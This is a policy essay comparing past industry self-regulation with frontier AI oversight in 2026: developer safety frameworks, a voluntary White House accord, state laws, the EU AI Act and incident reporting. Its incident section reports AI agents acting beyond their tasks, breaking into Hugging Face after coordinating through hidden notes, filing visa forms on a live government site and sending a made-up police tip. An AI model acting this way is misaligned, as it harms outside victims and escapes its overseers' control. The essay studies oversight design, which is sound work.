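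When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme might also have done some good by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. The study is fairly good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress on toxic emissions, but weak evidence that it slowed them down. It did not measure accidents or workers' safety.

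The industry later tightened the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. If so, two outsiders using public data helped bring about improvements that years of meetings between members had not.

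### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside verification helps only if the verifiers tell the truth. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Sensible safeguards barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify a firm for a false report, but the plant still chose and paid its auditor.

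Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. A plant that wanted a clean report had no reason to pay for them, and a strict auditor would have lost customers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly moved about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each plant under the new rules an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In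 the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Repeat visits showed that, under the old rules, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting a pollution limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new rules, the share of false readings fell by 80 per cent, to around 6 per cent.

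Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. The incentives changed what the same firms reported, so it is hard to argue that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28 per cent drop. Part of this difference came from a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and limiting the influence of extreme readings roughly halved it. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and often still exceeded the limits.

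The way the regulator punished plants probably explains this. When its inspectors found a plant emitting more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power over 70 per cent of the time. For plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. More honest audits seem to have frightened the plants most at risk of punishment, and would presumably have achieved much less if the regulator had punished nobody.

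The trial can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat visits together. The accuracy bonus, added a year later, may have had an effect of its own, since auditors' pollution readings jumped as soon as it began, relative to those under the old rules. Duflo and her colleagues warn that the effect of the new system could fade if the engineers making the repeat visits began to collude with auditors.

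Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. Few pilot studies lead to a change on that scale. However, the trial does not show how well those two measures work without the repeat visits and bonuses.

### Peer review in nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the strongest case in favour of self-regulation. American utilities founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits a panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter with the idea. But INPO's directors later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that people in the industry saw the need for it within weeks of the accident. They said the industry had "equated safety with compliance" with regulation. The firms had relied too much on their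 regulator, which is the reverse of the problem described in most of the admissions since 2008.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other utilities, who spend roughly two weeks watching people work and looking for weaknesses that an inspector checking compliance with rules might miss. It then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive. The heads of all the utilities meet every year and learn how the other utilities did.

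James Ellis, who ran INPO at the time of the 2010 oil spill, said it worked partly because of numerical grades, pressure from the rest of the industry, insurance rates and confidentiality. Plant staff may speak more frankly to visitors who won't publish what they hear, but confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the grades are deserved.

The utilities' mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney, a writer who much prefers INPO to the NRC, says an owner could hardly insure a plant without belonging. Federal rules require owners to carry insurance, so leaving INPO is not a practical option. In its account in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO, which had 27 members in 2007, emphasised their continuous membership.

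The owners also have an unusual reason to want strict inspections. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if one reactor causes more damage than its own insurance covers, the owners of all the others have to contribute. A careless nuclear operator can therefore cost its rivals money directly, whereas a chemical company that ignored Responsible Care could harm its rivals' reputations.

INPO sets standards for the nuclear industry but leaves lobbying to a separate body, the Nuclear Energy Institute. In the oil industry, API did both. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported an industry representative's complaint that API's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning a level that almost every company could already meet.

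The NRC backs this system with its power to close plants. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a troubled plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Peer pressure alone can fail for a long time. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the utility did not reform it. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the utility's directors to condemn its management, and its top executives soon left.

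American reactors did become much more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times for every 7,000 hours it ran, and by the late 1990s it did so less than once. Each unplanned shutdown stresses equipment and tests the safety systems, so the shutdown rate is a reasonable measure of how well people run a plant. Reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s.

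It is much harder to say how much of this was due to INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's leaders credited self-regulation with transforming the industry, but they were not neutral. Other changes may also have contributed. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Many reactors were new in 1980, and their operators were still learning. Several poor performers closed in the 1990s, which raised the average for those that remained, and competition in electricity markets gave owners a stronger reason to avoid shutdowns. Every operator joined INPO, so, unlike with Responsible Care, there are no non-members to compare them with.

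Both layers of oversight missed the same fault at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. GAO's 2004 report, reprinted in a U.S. Senate hearing record, criticised the NRC for not catching the problem. INPO had not found it during its visits either.

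### What separates the better cases from the worse

Five conditions distinguish the arrangements that worked from those that did not. The table compares Responsible Care as King and Lenox studied it, the SEC's programme for investment banks, both versions of Gujarat's audits, and INPO.

| Arrangement | Public backstop | Penalties in practice | Who checked | Independent access to raw information | Could a firm leave? |
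|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | None tied to the codes | None | The company itself | None required by the codes | Yes |
| SEC programme | Weak, since the SEC lacked clear legal authority over the parent companies | None against Bear Stearns for its mortgage holdings | SEC staff and the banks' internal auditors | Partial; the banks supplied the risk figures | Yes, at a cost |
| Gujarat, old rules | Strong on paper | Severe for the worst polluters | An auditor the plant chose and paid | Seldom, apart from the regulator's inspections | Not legally |
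| Gujarat, new rules | The same | The same | An auditor assigned at random and paid centrally | Yes, through repeat measurements | Not legally |
| INPO | The NRC can close a plant | Higher premiums and pressure from other owners | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Yes, inside the plant | Hardly |

A regulator that can step in as a *backstop* lets weaker arrangements threaten companies with government action. At Peach Bottom, years of criticism from other utilities achieved little until the NRC acted. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, told reporters in 2010 that any oil industry version of INPO would be in addition to strong federal regulation. But an agency has to be willing to use its powers, and at Silicon Valley Bank the Federal Reserve was not.

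*Sanctions* short of closure matter because a regulator will seldom close a plant or a bank over a moderate fault. An insurer can respond to a small fault by raising the premium slightly. King and Lenox concluded that industry programmes probably need penalties from "informed outsiders", because a trade association is reluctant to punish its own members and competition law limits how far it can do so.

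The evidence is strongest for *independent auditors*, because Gujarat tested the change in a randomised trial, although as part of a package of changes. INPO meets this condition even though the industry funds it, because all the owners pay collectively and a plant can't replace its reviewers with more lenient ones. Collective funding wouldn't help if the whole industry wanted leniency, so the shared liability for accidents is also important.

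Safety oversight can be independent even inside one organisation. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine to non-combat causes about every three years. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy set up a safety programme that made different officers responsible for managing cost and schedule, approving designs, and enforcing the safety rules. The oil spill commission noted that no submarine certified under the programme has been lost since. A company might find it harder to keep these roles apart because, unlike the Navy, it has to make a profit.

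*Access to raw information* lets an outsider find out what a firm has not reported. The engineers in Gujarat took their own samples from the same pipes and chimneys. The SEC mostly received the output of the banks' models, and the FAA learned about MCAS from Boeing's descriptions of it. Even an honest, well-paid auditor would struggle to find what a company left out if they could see only the company's summary.

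The evidence is thinnest for the last condition, *no free exit*. The SEC's programme supports it only weakly, because the banks had good reasons to stay. A legal requirement to take part also does little if the regulator doesn't enforce it. In Gujarat, about three in ten of the plants in the trial filed no audit in a given year, although the regulator could have closed them for it. Duflo and her colleagues found signs that some especially dirty plants didn't file under the old rules.

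## How far frontier AI oversight relies on the companies

A developer of frontier AI in the United States can withdraw from most of the arrangements meant to keep its models safe. It writes its own safety framework and can change it. It decides whether to let the federal government test a model before release. Six companies have signed a White House accord that carries no penalties. A few states and the European Union have binding rules, but the developer still does most of the testing under them.

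### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

In a safety framework, an AI developer names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for each and promises safeguards for models that cross it. The developer then tests its new models, decides whether any has crossed a threshold, and applies the promised safeguards. This is full self-regulation, because the company writes the rules, checks its own compliance and enforces them.

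Banks that used internal models had a similar conflict of interest, but researchers could eventually compare the banks' predictions with actual loan defaults. Nobody has comparable data for a threshold on biological weapons, so a lenient threshold could go unnoticed for much longer than a lenient estimate of credit risk.

Anthropic had promised more than most developers. Its framework included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the framework without that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

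There is a serious argument for Anthropic's change to its pledge. If one careful company stops while the others carry on, the less careful ones take the lead and the public may be no safer. But every company in a close race can use that argument, and a close race is when developers are most tempted to skip precautions. Anthropic also needed nobody's permission to make the change and gave up no legal benefit, whereas a bank that left the SEC's programme would have lost its favourable capital treatment.

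### Government testing by invitation

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Khan (2026) discusses for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The order led to a voluntary scheme in which federal officials examine frontier models before release.

The administration explained the scheme to the leading companies in August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before launch. Officials from several agencies then test it in a secure setting that logs who uses it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using benchmarks that the government may classify. Reports suggested that the scheme covers state-of-the-art closed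 models that pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition.

This is voluntary supervision, like the SEC's programme for investment banks. It has one advantage over a safety framework, which is that people outside the company test the model themselves. But a company that joined by choice can still release the model if the officials find something alarming.

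Some critics think the government has more power than that. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". He may be right that a company would hesitate to defy the National Security Agency, especially if it hoped to sell to the government. But this power depends on who is in office and how much a company wants their goodwill, and outsiders can't see whether anyone has used it.

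Officials also review models late under the scheme. They reportedly asked for versions as close to launch as possible, so they would not see a model during the months when only the company's staff and test systems use it. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model was among those behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review just before launch would probably have come too late to prevent that.

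Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also appear to fall outside the scheme, including Chinese models that worry officials in Washington. Nolan reports that some people think leaving open models out could push customers towards "government-approved" closed ones. If that happened, the large companies would have an advantage over rivals that could not join, and a commercial reason to stay in the scheme, as the investment banks did when SEC supervision gave them easier access to Europe.

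### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four "layers" of controls and audits in a one-page accord of 29 September 2026. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review points out that it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation in response to that summer's AI safety failures.

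Under the accord, each company will monitor its models during training and use for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which reproduces much of the text, also quotes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". These internal controls must be "robust", but the accord contains no test of robustness.

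An internal team of company staff will check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. Like Boeing's authorised engineers, they are paid by the company to judge their colleagues' work. But Boeing's engineers have a legal duty to the FAA, and since 2020 federal law has penalised supervisors who blatantly interfere with them. The accord gives an AI developer's team no such duty or protection. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is true, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger, and another team will help only if executives have to act on its findings.

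Under the accord, each company will "partner with" an outside auditor or evaluator. National Law Review notes that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence and no testing methods. Unless the companies arrange something better, each will choose and pay its own auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old rules.

The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor will assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that every control worked even if none covered the most dangerous thing a model could do. Japan's nuclear guidelines had the same weakness before Fukushima.

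A board committee of independent directors will receive reports from the internal team and the auditor and make sure the company corrects any problems. This could help if managers are hiding bad news from the board. But directors answer to the company's owners, so relying on the committee means assuming, much as Greenspan did, that people who represent the owners will restrain a dangerous business. The accord does not require the committee to delay a model after a bad report.

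The companies' promises vary in strength from one sentence to the next. They "believe every company is responsible" for developing its technology safely, which is an opinion. National Law Review paraphrases the four layers as things companies "should" do. Near the end, the companies write more firmly that each of them is "committed to doing this". They add that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, which does not commit any of them to supporting a bill.

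The accord contains no penalties, names no auditors, does not require companies to publish audit reports and puts no federal agency in charge. National Law Review considers these gaps understandable in a short voluntary document. It also sees value in the design, because a legal duty to have effective controls and independent tests might stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. That is a fair argument for a future law built on the accord, but under the accord itself the public would have to take a company's word that it had passed its audit.

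The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Oil companies came to write many of their own safety rules this way, through the American Petroleum Institute. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. The companies may therefore find it easier to agree on mild standards than to punish a member that breaks them.

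The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

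These deadlines make the accord more concrete, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the companies may hire auditors a month before settling the minimum standards, and it isn't clear what the auditors will measure the controls against until then.

### What a broken promise could cost

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. American consumer-protection law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used it against companies that break their own privacy policies. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that falsely tells customers an independent auditor has checked its controls.

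The FTC would have a strong case against a company that promised an audit that never took place, but it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust" or that the company did not sincerely "believe" something. This gives companies a reason to promise less, and their lawyers a reason to replace exact thresholds in safety frameworks with general aims.

A company can also avoid deception by changing its promise before it breaks it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order against the practice and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. These powers don't let the agency examine a model before release.

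Within days of the accord, the FTC was preparing for legal action against AI companies over product safety, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. But the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead a White House task force meant to keep America ahead in AI. This gives him a milder version of the conflict at the MMS, which had to both expand offshore drilling and police it.

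The Justice Department announced its own AI task force in November. One of its aims is to stop companies from misusing AI for fraud or other unlawful conduct, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It will write guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge a company's compliance measures. But it will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

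### The binding rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law written for frontier developers. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes a once-voluntary promise enforceable. But these companies set their own thresholds, and they can weaken their frameworks if they publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

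California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. A manufacturer that hides a flight-control system from the FAA faces the same maximum fine, but the FAA can also refuse to certify the aircraft. California has no such power over frontier AI models because it doesn't certify them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

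Illinois's SB 315 will require outside safety audits from 2028. These should catch developers that don't follow their own frameworks, provided the auditors are free to be strict.

California has dealt with the auditors separately, in SB 813 and AB 1405, which Crowell & Moring describe as creating a process to validate AI auditors. This fills one of the accord's gaps, since a company could hardly claim independent scrutiny from a firm that the state had rejected. But Gujarat's regulator could also disqualify auditors, and that did not keep them honest while the plants chose and paid them.

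The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

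The Commission is therefore the closest thing frontier AI has to a backstop. But developers can launch models without its approval, and the Commission can remove a model only from the European market. It also relies at first on companies' own tests to identify which models need closer scrutiny, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's early description of the MAX.

| Arrangement | Who does the testing | Who can stop a release |
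|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | The developer | The developer |
| June 2026 testing scheme | Federal officials, if the developer submits the model | The developer |
| White House accord | The developer; an outside auditor checks its controls | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer; the state can seek fines |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody; they concern the auditors | Nobody under these laws |
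| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | The developer; the state can seek fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, with outside audits from 2028 | The developer; an audit is not an approval |
| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission can run its own tests | The developer before launch; the Commission can have a model withdrawn afterwards |

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

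Every arrangement in the table depends on someone noticing when a model does something dangerous. In 2026, AI agents (models that can use software and act on their own) repeatedly reached computer systems outside the companies training or testing them, which gave many chances to see who noticed.

Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers later traced the episode back to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Investigators often find such signs in hindsight, but these were in the company's own records, where no outside regulator could have looked.

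In other cases the developer noticed first, but slowly. Between May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The company disclosed this in October and reported it to the government itself, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department said it had processed none of the applications and that its systems were never compromised.

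In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga lists longer delays. His figures are second-hand, and Mitiga sells protection against this kind of intrusion.

| Incident | Delay |
|---|---|
| An Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to police in Philadelphia on 18 July | Nobody detected it for 72 days |
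| A breach in Australia involving OpenAI | OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later |
| A breach by Google's Gemini in May | Google took about four months to confirm it |

A long delay can mean that the company did not know about the incident, or that it knew and did not tell anyone. In the Philadelphia case the company did not know, while the figure for Australia does not separate the two causes and could include both. The difference matters for reform because a reporting deadline usually starts when the company discovers the incident. A deadline can make an honest company report sooner once it has the facts, but it does not help anyone discover what an unmonitored agent has done.

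*Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a November Reuters report carried by CNA, confirms that companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Those researchers had no right to see the developers' records, so a regulator with that right would probably find more incidents.

No one knows what share of incidents the companies caught. Four developers disclosed about 30 between July and October, while the Mitiga executive says there were probably more than 80. Neither total includes incidents that nobody has noticed. The FAA could at least work out what share of the known violations Boeing had reported, because the agency's own inspectors had found many of the others.

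The incident laws would also have missed some of these cases. California's reporting duty mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make such harm more likely. It wouldn't cover an agent filing visa forms. Regulators who want to spot a pattern early would also need reports of harmless incidents, just as aviation authorities collect reports of near misses.

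### From warnings to incentives

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, to coordinate federal policy on AI. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI.) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it until about mid-February 2027 to finish its work, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

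Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force told developers they must report incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But no federal law backed the warning. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its charter calls for recommendations under the government's existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

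The day after that meeting, three federal agencies (NIST, CISA and the NSA) listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing, in a paper called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The practices include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, shutting agents down and notifying the government. The paper defines an incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take. This definition leaves out cases in which an attacker tricked the agent, although a break-in harms the victim either way.

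Clayton said on 17 October that the Force was considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. By 12 November, its emphasis had moved from threats to incentives. At a meeting that day, officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them, according to the Bloomberg account relayed by Shorouk News. The White House statement summarised by Reuters describes a narrower discussion of how banks, energy suppliers and other critical businesses could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

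The case for protecting companies from punishment when they report incidents depends on whether they were victims or were responsible for the harm. A bank that reports a break-in is a victim, and punishing it would discourage others from reporting, whereas a developer whose agent broke in is responsible for the harm. Leniency toward developers might still produce more reports, as it seems to at the FAA. But the FAA also sends its own inspectors into factories, so a company that keeps quiet has some chance of being caught.

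At the end of November, the companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

### How the old forms of trust compare

Most of the ways regulators trusted banks, aircraft makers and oil companies now have a counterpart in AI. Where there is none, it is usually because the United States has no AI regulator with a comparable job.

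| Form of reliance in an earlier case | Counterpart in frontier AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Greenspan's trust that self-interest would make banks careful | The accord's premise that each company is responsible for its own safety | People outside the company could bear most of the harm from an AI accident |
| The SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks | The June 2026 testing scheme | The SEC published its rules |
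| Banks' internal models | Thresholds in safety frameworks | Regulators had to approve a bank's models; no American agency approves the thresholds |
| The FSA's trust in senior managers | The accord's board committees | Britain can now penalise individual bank executives; the accord has no penalties |
| The FAA's delegation of approvals to Boeing employees | No counterpart | No American agency approves AI models, so none has approvals to delegate |
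| The FAA's dependence on Boeing to report changes and violations | Developers' own incident reports | The FAA could also send inspectors |
| Safety standards written by oil companies and Japanese utilities | The signatories' meetings to set standards | The MMS made many of the oil industry's standards binding |
| Spill plans that the MMS approved without proper checks | Incident plans in safety frameworks | BP needed approval for its plan; California requires only that developers publish theirs |
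| Gujarat's auditors, chosen and paid by the plants | The accord's external auditors | Gujarat's auditors had to report to the regulator |
| Nuclear peer review, backed by the NRC's power to close a plant | No counterpart | Developers have neither a shared inspectorate nor an American regulator that can shut them down |

Comparing AI oversight with the FAA's oversight of Boeing makes AI oversight look stronger than it is, because American AI developers need no approval that a regulator could delegate. Boeing's engineers had too much influence over the approval of the MAX, but Boeing still needed that approval, and the FAA could ground the aircraft when it crashed.

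### Whether anyone has admitted relying too much

In the statements described here, the Force's leaders made no admission like Greenspan's or Whitaker's. They blamed the companies rather than the government's reliance on them, though another official may have come closer to an admission. Clayton said that developers are responsible if their products hack into websites, and that Americans want the government to be the "cop on the beat". The second remark implies that Americans want more policing than they have had, but he did not say that the government had been wrong to leave it to the companies.

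Before a disaster, officials seldom admit that they relied too much on industry, and AI incidents so far have done limited damage. Clayton also took office too recently to be responsible for most of the policy, so an admission from him would be more like Whitaker's than Greenspan's.

Clayton was a Wall Street lawyer who represented Goldman Sachs during the 2008 crisis and later chaired the SEC (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). When he explained to The Wall Street Journal how AI oversight might develop, he cited the risk models that financial firms developed with the Federal Reserve and the SEC as an example of how an industry and its regulators can work out rules through discussion (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*). The SEC's programme that let investment banks calculate their capital with such models came out of a similar discussion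 in 2004.

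## Proposals to copy aviation, nuclear or financial oversight for AI

Clayton took his precedent from finance. Other proposals copy aircraft certification, the nuclear industry's peer review or ordinary negligence law. Some of the most detailed come from AI companies. Nearly all these proposals would leave much of the checking to private organisations, so it still matters who chooses the checkers, what they can see and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

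### Testing on the FAA's model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June 2026 for the government to regulate frontier AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Anthropic had previously supported laws that made developers publish their safety procedures, because it thought nobody yet understood the risks well enough to write good rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that the risks were now clear enough for binding regulation. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks.

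Amodei suggested that either a government agency "similar to the FAA" or private organisations licensed by the government could do the testing. But the FAA also relies on private testing, and it delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing employees. An AI agency that closely copied the FAA would let Anthropic's staff approve many of the tests on Anthropic's models.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's essay would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer, which would make them more independent than Boeing's engineers. They would also see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and could publish their disagreements with the company.

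The FAA's main strength is that an airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until the agency approves it. Under the options in Anthropic's framework, a developer could release a model without approval, and the government would need grounds to act against it. Developers would publish test results when they released a model, and outside evaluators would review the risk reports that developers issue every six months. If something was wrong, the government could fine the company, bar it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic's announcement of the proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, ties the fines to worldwide revenue, so they could be large, whereas California's law caps them at $1 million per violation.

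To prevent arbitrary decisions, one of the options would limit the agency further, allowing it to act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and never on its own assessment of the danger. An official who spotted a hazard that the developer and the evaluator had both missed could do nothing about it. The FAA used its authority badly over the MAX, but it could act on its own judgement.

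OpenAI's own June proposal was weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release and that most of the institutions the plan depends on do not exist yet. Anthropic concedes that there is no mature field of independent evaluators.

Approval at release would also come too late for some dangers. An aircraft can't hurt anyone while it is still being designed, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Amodei (2026) widened his proposal to deal with this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), risk assessments would cover training and internal use, and the government could block training as well as release. Developers would also have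 to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, and it postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's call for regulation was poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted much stronger measures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

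A regulator with the legal power to block AI models would not depend on developers' consent, unlike the SEC in 2004, which could supervise investment banks only if they agreed. But that power alone would not stop the regulator from approving a model on incomplete information, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX even though it could have refused approval.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's other proposal deals more directly with missing information. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he argued that the industry should slow down and committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators permanently. They would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could remove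 sensitive details, but not findings it disliked. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to "do the same".

An outsider with that sort of access to Boeing might have found the 2013 memo about playing down MCAS, or noticed the 2016 redesign. An outsider at OpenAI might have seen the notes that agents were leaving each other two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

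Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began working inside Anthropic in October. They resemble Boeing's authorised engineers, who also work inside the company they check. The table compares the two groups.

| | Boeing's authorised engineers | METR's evaluators at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs them | Boeing | METR |
| Whom they report to | The FAA for their findings; Boeing's managers for their careers | METR, which can publish what they find |
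| Can they halt work? | They can refuse to approve a design, which may hold up the certificate | No; they can only report a danger |
| Legal basis | Federal law and FAA rules | An agreement with Anthropic |

METR's staff have less reason to please the company, but they also have less authority over it. This difference in authority also weakens Amodei's comparison with banks, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can give the bank orders. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed that even the power to give orders may not be enough.

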